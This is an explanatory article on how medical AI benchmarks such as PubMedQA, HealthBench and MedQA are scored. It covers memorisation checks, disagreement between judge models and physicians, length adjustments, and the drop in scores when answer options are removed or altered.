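Researchers can measure how much a question depends on the evidence supplied with it by removing that evidence. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) removed the abstracts from the PubMedQA test questions. GPT-4 then scored 39.6%, well below the 55.2% it would have scored by always answering "yes". With passages retrieved from a search of medical texts, including PubMed, it scored 70.6%. The same search made little difference on MedQA, where GPT-4 scored 84.0% without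 it and 82.8% with it.

The type of text searched also matters. GPT-3.5 scored 36.0% on the PubMedQA questions without any search. With the same search method, it scored 66.2% using passages from PubMed but only 30.2% using passages from textbooks. A textbook can explain how statins work, but it is unlikely to report what happened to the patients in one particular study. PubMed probably contains the abstract that the question came from, including its conclusion.

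Newer models have the same difficulty. *SEMA-RAG* reports scores of 38.4% to 53.6% for five models that answered the PubMedQA questions without evidence, all below the score for always saying "yes". These scores don't necessarily mean that the models know little medicine, because a sensible reader who hasn't seen the study might well answer "maybe", which is right only 11% of the time.

A PubMedQA score obtained without the abstracts therefore measures something different from the usual one. Both are reported under the same name, so comparing published scores requires checking which version the researchers used.

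*CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tests whether models can critically appraise research articles, but general medical knowledge is enough to answer a few of its questions without the article. It compares models given the full article, only the abstract, or neither. GPT-4o-mini did almost as well with the abstract as with the full article, so a high score on the benchmark doesn't prove that a model can work through a whole paper.

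### What a memorised answer is worth

Leaked answers can raise a model's score less when the evidence is supplied, because the score is already high. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that, on questions derived from systematic reviews, GPT-4o-mini scored 60.3% with no context, 91.6% with the correct abstract and 58.1% with a random one. If the model had memorised every answer, it could have gained nearly 40 points without the abstract but only about 8 with it.

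Memorisation can still help when a benchmark supplies the source text, since a model that has memorised a PubMedQA label can answer without using the abstract. The original abstracts are also public, so a model may have been trained on the conclusion that PubMedQA removes, even if it was never trained on the benchmark. LongHealth is less exposed to this second kind of leak because its patients are fictional and appear only in the benchmark and copies of it.

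In LongHealth, a memorised answer can lead a model to choose the wrong option. A model that has learned "Mrs. Keller, levofloxacin" will be right in the first two tasks, but in the third it will choose D when the correct option is F. A model that has learned the third task's answers would still score full marks on that task, because the correct option is always F.

A low score without the evidence doesn't prove that a model never saw the questions. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, makes this point about a related dataset, in which a model reads a clinical trial report and decides whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. Li's model scored 92.7% with the article and 51.6% without it. But Li had always trained it with articles, so it might fail without one even if its base model had seen the test.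 The article could also help the model recall a memorized answer that it wouldn't recall from the question alone.

A more direct check is to change the evidence or the question so that the correct answer changes too. Li swapped the two treatments in each question, which should have turned "increased" into "decreased" and vice versa. The model reversed only 66.5% of these answers. For the rest, it may have reproduced memorized results or misread the questions, but either way it didn't follow the comparison as written.

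Another approach is to ask for the evidence along with the answer. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, follows each question about a patient with one about which notes support the answer. Its strictest score gives credit only if both replies earn full marks, so a model that had memorised only the first answer would still have to find the right notes.

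## How does HealthBench score a free-text answer?

PubMedQA and LongHealth score an answer by whether it matches the recorded option. A HealthBench answer is free text, so its score also depends on who wrote the criteria, how many points each one is worth and which model applies them.

### The conversations and their criteria

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. A language model wrote some of its 5,000 conversations around situations that physicians considered important. Others came from physicians trying to make a model fail, and others started as health questions that people type into search engines. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply.

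The 262 contributing physicians came from 60 countries and covered 49 languages and 26 medical fields, according to *TheraAgent* (2026), which tested a treatment-planning system on part of the benchmark. HealthBench has 48,562 different criteria, according to *HealthBench*, a National Law Review article for lawyers.

Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes: emergency referrals, seeking missing context, global health, health data tasks, responding under uncertainty, depth of response, and fitting the language to the user's expertise. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following. Scores can be broken down by theme to find which conversations a model handles badly, or by axis to find what is wrong with its replies.

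A good reply in one country can fail criteria written for another. *JHealthBench-L* adapted 79 conversations for Japan, where, for example, the emergency number is 119 and some cough syrups have different ingredients. It graded 18 models against both the adapted criteria and a plain machine translation. Verdicts differed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text had changed, compared with 7.3% when the judge model repeated its grading. The models' ranking changed much less, so a translated test may still rank models roughly correctly while misjudging many individual replies.

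OpenAI also released two subsets. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that were difficult for the leading models of early 2025. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 general criteria, and a criterion applies to a conversation only if at least two physicians approved it for that conversation. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2% on the full set, 46.2% on Hard and 95.7% on Consensus.

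### From verdicts to a score

Suppose a user writes: "I'm 32 weeks pregnant and I've had a headache since yesterday. Can I take ibuprofen?" A headache this late in pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. An invented rubric for the reply might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen at this stage of pregnancy | +7 | Yes |
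| Lists warning signs of pre-eclampsia and says to seek care if they appear | +5 | No |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | +3 | Yes |
| Says that headaches in late pregnancy are nothing to worry about | −6 | Yes |

The reply earns 7 + 3 − 6 = 4 points. The positive criteria add up to 15, so the score is 4/15, or 27%.

In general, the score for conversation *i* is

*sᵢ* = Σⱼ *pᵢⱼmᵢⱼ* / Σⱼ max(*pᵢⱼ*, 0),

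where *pᵢⱼ* is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *mᵢⱼ* is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not. The model's overall score is the plain average of *sᵢ* over all conversations, so a conversation with 15 positive points counts as much as one with 60. If the average falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the scoring program moves it to the nearer end, which is called clipping.

HealthBench clips only the average, so individual replies can score below zero. A reply that met only the last criterion in the table would score −6/15, or −40%, lowering the average. Averages of −2% and −20% would both appear as zero after clipping. This matters mainly on the Hard subset, where GPT-4o scores exactly 0.0 in OpenAI's chart.

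A harmful statement lowers a reply's score but doesn't cancel the points earned elsewhere. Another reply that listed the warning signs but never answered the question about ibuprofen would score 5/15, or 33%. That is close to the 27% for the reply with the false reassurance, although the two would have very different consequences for a woman with pre-eclampsia. Assessing safety therefore requires looking at the negative criteria separately.

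### Do judge models agree with physicians?

HealthBench's standard judge is GPT-4.1. To test it, OpenAI asked physicians to mark whether replies met the consensus criteria, and compared their verdicts with the model's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the physicians' data, which contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one reply paired with one criterion, and most cases received verdicts from two physicians.

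GPT-4.1's verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.709 when scored against the physicians' verdicts. The physicians chose "met" 77.0% of the time, so a judge that always returned "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.44, because the metric penalizes giving the same answer every time, as it does for always answering "yes" on PubMedQA.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, with agreement between 55% and 75% in both comparisons. This is a modest standard, because physicians often disagree. Their votes were split in 22.5% of cases, and in the Japanese adaptation, two physicians gave the same verdict on only 75.6% of 911 shared items.

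Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter or more lenient than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation raised the odds of a split vote about two and a half times, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

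A bigger gap in the validation is that the physicians' verdicts cover only the 34 general criteria, while nearly all of the 48,562 criteria in the full benchmark each apply to only one conversation. A judge might be reliable on whether a reply refers an emergency to hospital but much less reliable on whether it gives the right dose of a particular drug.

Agreement on single verdicts is also a poor measure of the total score's accuracy. A judge's random mistakes in both directions mostly cancel out over tens of thousands of verdicts, but a consistent slight bias towards leniency adds up.

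### The worst of several replies

Models often give different replies to the same message, so HealthBench has a second measure, called worst-at-*k*. The model answers each conversation *k* times, and only the lowest score counts. The result is again an average over conversations.

If three replies to the pregnant woman scored 80%, 75% and 20%, their mean would be 58% and their worst-at-3 score 20%. The mean is a fair summary for comparing models, but the woman sees only one reply, which might be the one that scored 20%. Worst-at-*k* never rises as *k* grows, so scores are comparable only at the same *k*. The judge's mistakes also affect the measure, since the lowest score may belong to a reply that the judge marked too harshly.

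### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians with their work. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary of the paper for clinicians, 190 physicians in 50 countries produced it. They talked with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff, either during ordinary work or while trying to expose its weaknesses. The physician who created a conversation also wrote its rubric, with criteria worth −10 to +10 points, and rated the model's reply from 1 to 7. Another physician then reviewed the case, and a final round of review settled any remaining problems.

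OpenAI selected 525 cases from 15,079 candidates. Of these, 256 ask for advice on diagnosis or treatment, 142 for help with writing and documentation, and 78 for help with medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases come from deliberate attacks and that the selection over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean a model gives poor answers to half of clinicians' everyday questions.

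The physicians judged difficulty by how well OpenAI's models had responded. As with MedXpertQA, this probably makes the benchmark somewhat harder for the models used in the selection than for others. A later OpenAI model may have overcome the earlier models' weaknesses and no longer be at a disadvantage.

HealthBench Professional also includes replies by physicians. Each physician answered cases in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access but no AI. These replies scored 43.7%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.4 and 59.0% for the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians.

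The physicians' replies are better understood as a point of comparison than as an upper bound on human performance, which is how OpenMFM describes them. A careful specialist might answer a colleague's question correctly in three sentences and lose many points for omitting details that another physician had put in the rubric. The result shows that ChatGPT for Clinicians meets more of the rubric criteria than a specialist does, but it doesn't show whether its replies lead to better care.

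### Correcting for length

A long reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. In OpenAI's tests, as OpenMFM reports them, raising a model's verbosity setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters per reply and 3.9 points to the score. HealthBench Professional therefore uses a length-adjusted score. On a scale from 0 to 100, the adjustment is

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (*L* − 2,000)/500,

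where *L* is the length of the reply in characters. An extra 1,300 characters cost 3.8 points, which almost exactly cancels the gain from the higher verbosity setting. OpenMFM mentions only a deduction for replies above 2,000 characters, but *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that gave open models extra medical training, applied the formula in both directions, so shorter replies gained points.

Adjusting for length can change the conclusion of an experiment. The MeditronFO team applied the adjustment to the original HealthBench, which normally has none. After the extra training, EuroLLM-22B's raw score rose from 39.9% to 43.5%, but its average reply grew from 2,233 to 4,534 characters, and its adjusted score fell from 39.3% to 36.0%. For Apertus-70B, the adjustment reduced the gain from 10.0 points to 4.6.

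A fixed rate penalizes padding and useful detail equally. A 4,000-character discharge summary loses 5.9 points even if the next doctor needs every line. The adjustment may also fit some models and judges better than others, because the benefit of extra length depends on what a model adds and how strictly the judge grades it.

It isn't always clear whether published scores include the length adjustment. The *MDIA* paper reports 62.7% on HealthBench Professional for a system that combines several Gemini-based components, and compares this with 59.0% for ChatGPT for Clinicians. It gives the scoring formula without a length adjustment. If the reported score omits the adjustment, applying it to replies of 3,000 characters, the top of the system's usual target range, would subtract 2.9 points, most of the 3.7-point lead.

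### Why scores from different judges aren't comparable

The MeditronFO team had two judge models grade the same replies by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had already published scores for this model at the same low reasoning setting, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Judge model | Full set | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, as published by OpenAI | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
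| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

Qwen scored the same replies 9.4 points higher than Gemma did on the full set and 15.8 points higher on Hard. The comparison with GPT-4.1 as judge is slightly less direct because OpenAI graded a separate set of replies. But even at the highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's published score on the full set was 57.6%, lower than the score Gemma gave the model at the lowest setting, most likely because the judges were different.

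Gemma gave higher scores than GPT-4.1 on the full set and on Hard but lower scores on Consensus, so no single correction would make the three judges' scores comparable. Gemma seems to grade leniently on criteria written for one conversation and strictly on the general ones.

On OpenAI's validation data, Gemma's macro-F1 against physicians was 0.698, close to GPT-4.1's 0.709 and slightly above the 0.672 that physicians achieved against one another. Two judges can therefore agree with physicians about equally well and still produce scores that differ by 7 points on the full set and almost 12 on Hard. With Qwen as the judge, gpt-oss-120b would appear to score higher than GPT-5, for which OpenAI reported 67.2%.

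*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., June 2026) reports tests of models on 500 HealthBench conversations. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. That is about 21 points above OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5, but the procedure differed as well as the model. The researchers used only conversations with a single user message, let the models search the web, and replaced GPT-4.1 as grader with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which decided each criterion by majority vote. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed, so the 88.0% can't be compared with scores from the standard procedure.

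A score can also depend on how much of the conversation a program passes to the model. In HealthBench Professional, 115 of the 525 cases include an earlier user message that the last one builds on. A request such as "now give me a table" is hard to answer without knowing what the table should contain. The MDIA developers found that their system scored 52.2% when given only the last message and 58.5% when given the whole conversation, with GPT-5 as the judge in both tests.

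A useful report of a HealthBench score names the subset, the judge and the judge's settings, and states whether the score is adjusted for length. Comparisons between models are most reliable when one team has run all of them in the same way. *InclusionMed* does this for HealthBench Professional, using eight replies per case and adjusting each reply's score for length before averaging.

### One company as author, judge and contestant

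OpenAI created HealthBench, supplied its standard judge and competes on it. Two reviewers of a paper by Vishwanath and colleagues raised this as a problem. The paper's first version used GPT-4.1 as the only judge and ranked GPT-5 highest. One reviewer argued that OpenAI's models would have an advantage even if they had never seen the test, because the company trains them towards similar standards of style, caution and communication. The other thought OpenAI had very likely used inside knowledge of HealthBench when developing later models, but offered no direct evidence.

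OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that it measures progress in ChatGPT's health answers with HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, and that physicians help it define good replies. A company that repeatedly chooses between versions of a model by their HealthBench scores can end up with one that suits the benchmark unusually well, even if it never trains on the benchmark's conversations.

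The scoring has some safeguards. Physicians wrote the criteria, and OpenAI published the test data and scoring methods, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Outsiders can therefore read the rubrics, substitute another judge and compare its verdicts with the physicians', which is how the MeditronFO team found such large differences. But publishing the test also makes it more likely to end up in any developer's training data.

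Of the three judges, GPT-4.1 gave gpt-oss-120b the lowest score on the full set, although OpenAI made both models. This result offers little evidence that GPT-4.1 gives OpenAI's models extra points. It could still favour them, since its scores for other companies' models might fall even further below the other judges' scores.

The MDIA results have the same ambiguity. The final version of that Gemini-based system scored 65.9% when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded it and 62.7% when GPT-5.4 did. Gemini may give higher scores to replies from its own model family, or it may give higher scores to all replies. To find out, researchers would need to have several judges grade replies from several companies' models and check whether the gaps between companies change with the judge.

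Vishwanath and colleagues introduced the three-model panel in response to their reviewers. Under majority voting, GPT-5.2 can't credit its own reply unless Gemini or Claude agrees. However, the panel's models are still among those being tested, and they apply the same rubrics, so the panel doesn't remove any advantage that comes from OpenAI's idea of a good reply.

The researchers also asked 12 physicians to rate replies to 100 real questions from clinicians, without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 1 to 4, Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. On HealthBench, GPT had led Gemini by almost 9 points. This difference is consistent with HealthBench favoring models from OpenAI, which created it, but doesn't prove it, because the questions and the scale were different too. The researchers now treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as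 a supplement.

HealthBench Professional gives another reason for caution. On its writing and documentation tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 34.6% by itself and 64.1% inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, while on questions about diagnosis and treatment it scored about 51% either way. ChatGPT for Clinicians may write much better clinical documents, or OpenAI may have set it up to produce documents that score well on its own rubrics. Physicians who had not seen the rubrics could help decide between these explanations by comparing the two sets of documents blind.

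## How much of a multiple-choice score comes from the options themselves?

A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, unlike a HealthBench conversation, which has no options. In the allopurinol question, a model that couldn't name the enzyme without seeing the options might still recognise "xanthine oxidase" in the list, or rule out the other enzymes because it associates them with other drugs.

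Researchers measure how much the options help a model by removing or changing them and asking the same questions again. If the score falls, the model may have relied on eliminating wrong options, it may have memorised the original questions and options, or the new version may be harder. Of these explanations, only memorisation would indicate contamination.

### The same questions without their options

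In November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models: a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers, plus two open models of known size. Their 3,076 questions came from MedQA (1,273), the development split of MedMCQA (1,000), PubMedQA (500) and MedBullets (303).

Each model first answered the questions in the normal way. It then received the stems alone and wrote its own answers. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared these with the text of the correct option. Finally, the model received only the options and tried to reconstruct the hidden stem, which tests whether it had seen the question before. PubMedQA appears only in the normal setting, because its options are always yes, no and maybe. The comparison with and without options therefore covers 2,576 questions.

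| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (added) | 84.0% | 56.8% | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 28 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 30 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B (added) | 85.0% | 54.8% | 30 |
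| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 37 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 38 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40 |

Excluding the two added models, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The drop was 29 points on MedQA, 36 on MedMCQA and 28 on MedBullets.

Lucky guesses explain less than half of this. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its expected multiple-choice score is

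*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

With *k* at 50.9%, the expected score is 63.2%, 12 points higher than without options. The models actually averaged 19 points more than that. Either the options gave them useful information, or the test without options understated what they knew.

Removing the options also separated some models that had tied and reversed the order of others. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus both scored 94.7% on MedQA with options, but 76.5% and 70.2% without them. Across all three benchmarks, MedGemma 27B scored almost 9 points above GPT-OSS 20B with options and slightly below it without them.

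The larger model in each pair led by an average of 10.1 percentage points with options and 13.4 without, and the gap widened in all six pairs. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. But they note in their supplement that the widening disappears when the gap is measured in odds, the number of right answers per wrong answer. Based on average scores, the larger models gave 6.9 right answers per wrong one with options, about twice the smaller models' 3.4. Without options, the larger models gave 1.36 and the smaller models 0.79, a ratio of 1.7. The gap in percentage points widens partly because scores near 90% have little room to differ.

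### How much of the drop holds up?

Some stems can't be answered properly without their options. One MedMCQA question says that biofilm-forming bacteria cause antibiotic resistance by "all of the following except", and without the list almost anything would be a correct answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept such questions. For *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rewrite exam questions in open form and discard the ones it couldn't convert. It discarded about 28% of the MedMCQA development questions but only 14 of the 1,273 MedQA questions.

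These discards suggest a limit on how much unanswerable stems could lower scores. If 28% of Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedMCQA questions were unanswerable and the models got all of them wrong, their mean would rise from 41% to 57% on the rest, still roughly 20 points below their score with options. On MedQA, 14 questions are too few to explain a 29-point drop.

The marking is a bigger problem. The two teams tested three of the same models on MedQA and got very different results without options.

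| Model | Nananukul and Kejriwal: with → without options | Cocchieri and colleagues: with → without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6% → 68.2% | 91.8% → 89.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% → 62.0% | 85.8% → 83.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5% → 43.1% | 65.7% → 73.0% |

The teams' scores with options are nearly identical for the two GPT-OSS models, so the disagreement must come from how they asked or marked the open questions. The MedGemma 4B results are harder to interpret because even the scores with options differ by 20 points. The teams may have used different versions or prompts.

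Cocchieri and colleagues marked answers generously. Their judge, Qwen3-32B, was given all four options and chose the one closest in meaning to the model's answer. In one example, GPT-5-mini recommended antihistamine eye drops such as olopatadine, and the judge matched this to ketotifen, a different drug with a similar action. A judge that only checked whether the two names meant the same thing could reasonably have rejected the answer. But a judge with good medical knowledge may also match a vague answer to the correct option, which could be why most of the small models in *ReMedQA* scored higher without options than with them.

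When a model's answer matched none of the options, a second judge, usually Gemini-2.5-Flash, decided whether it was a valid alternative. For example, one question about a woman's nails referred to a picture missing from the dataset. GPT-5-mini guessed iron-deficiency anaemia, which matched none of the options, and Gemini accepted the answer. A medical expert reviewed 200 of these second verdicts and found about 81% fully correct and 7% partly acceptable. These verdicts affected at most 10% of the answers on any dataset, so mistakes in them can't account for a difference of more than 20 points.

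Nananukul and Kejriwal also checked their judge. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one, but those are the easy cases. They also hired a licensed veterinarian, who agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts and called the other borderline. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the veterinarian saw each verdict and its reason before deciding, which encourages agreement. Only 25 of the verdicts were rejections, too few to rule out that one in ten rejections is wrong.

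The researchers also wrote a more lenient rubric and released it with their code. They report no scores under it, so it is unknown how much of the 31-point drop would remain.

The differences between models are uncertain too. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models depend more on the options, because the two MedGemma models lost the most. But on MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B's loss was only average. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found that judge models' verdicts on French medical answers vary with the model that wrote the answer, which could also distort comparisons between models.

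Some of Qwen 3.5 9B's 37-point drop without the options may also come from reasoning less. With the options, it used its reasoning mode and processed about 5,700 tokens per question, including the prompt, compared with about 530 without them.

The evidence suggests that most large models score lower without the answer options, but the size of the drop depends greatly on how closely an answer must match the recorded one. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini lost 4 points under lenient marking and Llama 3.3 70B lost none. The 31-point average drop is best treated as the result of a strict test.

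### When the correct option disappears

Another approach keeps the multiple-choice format but removes the correct answer. To test whether models reason through medical questions or recognise familiar patterns, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the right answer should choose the new option, while one that relies on familiar patterns may choose a wrong one.

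A clinical expert then checked whether "none" was the only correct choice and approved 68 of the questions, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. The six models were DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. PcMed Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* reports that all six had to explain their reasoning step by step.

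Scimex's press notice *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got 6 of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. These counts seem to include only the extra errors that appeared after the change. If so, accuracy fell by about 9, 26 and 38 percentage points, respectively. With only 68 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way for DeepSeek and 12 for Llama.

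*ReMedQA* includes nearly the same change on a larger scale, with "None of the provided options" in place of the correct answer. These are the results on 1,259 MedQA questions:

| Model | Standard options | Correct option replaced by "none" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 41.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 65.7% | 4.7% |

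The 41-point loss for Llama 3.3 70B is close to the 38-point loss in the smaller experiment. Newer models lost less, but GPT-5-mini still lost 22 points. On MedMCQA, it fell from 82.5% to 45.0%.

MedGemma-4B's 4.7% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain the score, since the model answered 73.0% of the same questions correctly without any options. It must have avoided the "none" option almost every time. The test therefore partly measures whether a model will choose "none" when the right answer isn't listed. That ability matters in medicine, because a doctor's list of possible diagnoses may not include the right one, but it is different from medical knowledge.

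Models may also lose some marks unfairly, because if a question asks for the best next step and that option is gone, the second-best may become a defensible answer. The expert in the smaller experiment approved only 68 of 100 altered questions, while Cocchieri and colleagues used nearly the whole MedQA test set.

The drop isn't direct evidence of memorisation either. In *ReMedQA*, the "none" option takes the position of the answer it replaces, so a model that had memorised "the answer is C" would still be right. A model that had memorised the wording of the correct option could detect that it was missing. Memorisation would lower the score only of a model that chose the most familiar remaining option.

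### Seven versions of the same question

Changing the format can also show how stable a model's answers are. Cocchieri and colleagues gave 11 models seven versions of each question. Besides the standard, open and "none" versions, they used one with the correct option always in position D, one without letters, one with Roman numerals instead of letters, and one in which the model had to pick the three incorrect options.

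*ReAcc* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. *ReCon* is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, whether or not that answer is correct. The results in the table are averages over MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU.

| Model | Mean accuracy across versions | ReAcc | ReCon | ReAcc without the "none" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
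| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% | 60.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 24.9% |

A model's ReAcc can never exceed its lowest score on any single version of the questions. GPT-5-mini averaged 64.1% on the "none" version, so its ReAcc of 58.0% is close to the maximum possible. Much of what looks like general instability in the low ReAcc scores comes from that one change.

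Asking models for the three incorrect options is a useful check on whether a new version is simply a harder task. It requires the same medical knowledge as the standard question, and a random guess is still right one time in four. GPT-5-mini scored 90.1% on this version and 90.6% on the standard one, while Llama-3-8B fell from 65.6% on the standard version to 31.2%. The facts and options were unchanged, so Llama-3-8B's loss must come from the unfamiliar instructions. Other drops among small models may have the same cause.

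Labelling the options with Roman numerals lowered GPT-5-mini's average by almost 10 points but made no difference to Gemini-2.5-Flash's. Each model answered each version only once, and the reasoning models' answers vary somewhat from run to run, so a small part of the measured inconsistency is probably random.

### The order of the options

Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. They measured the spread between each model's highest and lowest scores. Small models generally had larger spreads, but shuffling also affected some of the strongest models.

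The team looked more closely at M-ARC, a small and difficult benchmark in their suite. They reran the same models without shuffling, which showed how much of the spread was due to chance.

| Model | Spread with shuffled options | Spread with a fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 points | 2 points |

The order of the options clearly affected Grok 4's results. For the other two models, the effect was only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Adding a fifth option to MedBullets questions also distracted Grok 4 more than the other two.

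In *ReMedQA*, always putting the correct answer in position D, where it appears least often in MedQA and MedMCQA, had almost no effect on the best models. GPT-5-mini's average fell from 90.6% to 90.1%, but MedGemma-4B's fell from 64.6% to 60.1%. Order effects are therefore too small to explain the large drops in the other experiments, but they can easily reverse the ranking of two models a point or two apart. Averaging over several random orders reduces this effect.

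Nananukul and Kejriwal tested the newest models in any of these experiments, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus. None of the experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. The results suggest that larger models handle shuffled options and unusual instructions better, but even the best models tested lost many points when the correct option was removed.

### Answering without the question

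Researchers can hide the question stem to find out how much information the options contain. Cocchieri and colleagues did this with three models, on questions where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU medical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 38.8% | 39.0% | 52.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.0% | 36.6% | 48.4% |

The models' explanations suggest several ways of beating chance. The options for one MedQA question were a foot brace, two operations and reassurance. GPT-5-mini inferred that the question was probably about a baby with an inward-turning foot, recalled that the flexible form usually corrects itself, and correctly chose reassurance. A MedMCQA question asked how long a dental gel takes to set, but the model recalled a different question, about a muscle relaxant that lasts three to four minutes, and chose "3-4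 mins", which happened to be right.

The foot question shows that a model can use medical knowledge to guess what a question was about. Such guessing differs from having memorised the question, although the test can't fully separate the two. The prompt told the models that they had trained on the dataset and should recall the answer if they could.

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot and colleagues (2025) used language models to write a textbook and multiple-choice questions about the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist. Models that had never seen the textbook averaged 64%, while physicians scored 27%, close to guessing among four options. The models couldn't have known the answers, so they must have found clues in the wording of the questions and options. This is the clearest evidence that such clues can raise a score without memorisation. However, questions written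 by language models may contain more of these clues than questions written by examiners, so the effect may be smaller on MedQA.

Questions about medical images have similar weaknesses. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025) found that leading models often chose the correct option even without the image. Warner and colleagues note that the order of the options also affected the models' answers. A correct answer without the image may come from the text, the options or memory.

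## How high can a score go when the answer key has errors?

A benchmark's ceiling is the expected score of a model that gives medically sound answers. It depends on how many items are faulty and how often a sound answer to a faulty item still matches the key.

The simplest fault is a wrong key, where someone recorded B when the answer was C. Questions can also be missing information, because many refer to a picture or a table of laboratory values that the dataset doesn't contain, and others lose text in copying. Without the sentence about the transplant patient's daily tablet, for example, nobody could confidently attribute his blood counts to azathioprine.

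Keys also go out of date. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the age at which it advises most women to begin routine mammograms from 50 to 40. An older question may have had the right key when it was written, but a model that follows current advice is now marked wrong. Other questions have two defensible answers but a key that accepts only one.

These faults don't all cost the same. If *uⱼ* is the share of items with fault *j*, and *rⱼ* is the chance that a sound model matches the key on those items, then

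ceiling = 1 − Σ *uⱼ*(1 − *rⱼ*).

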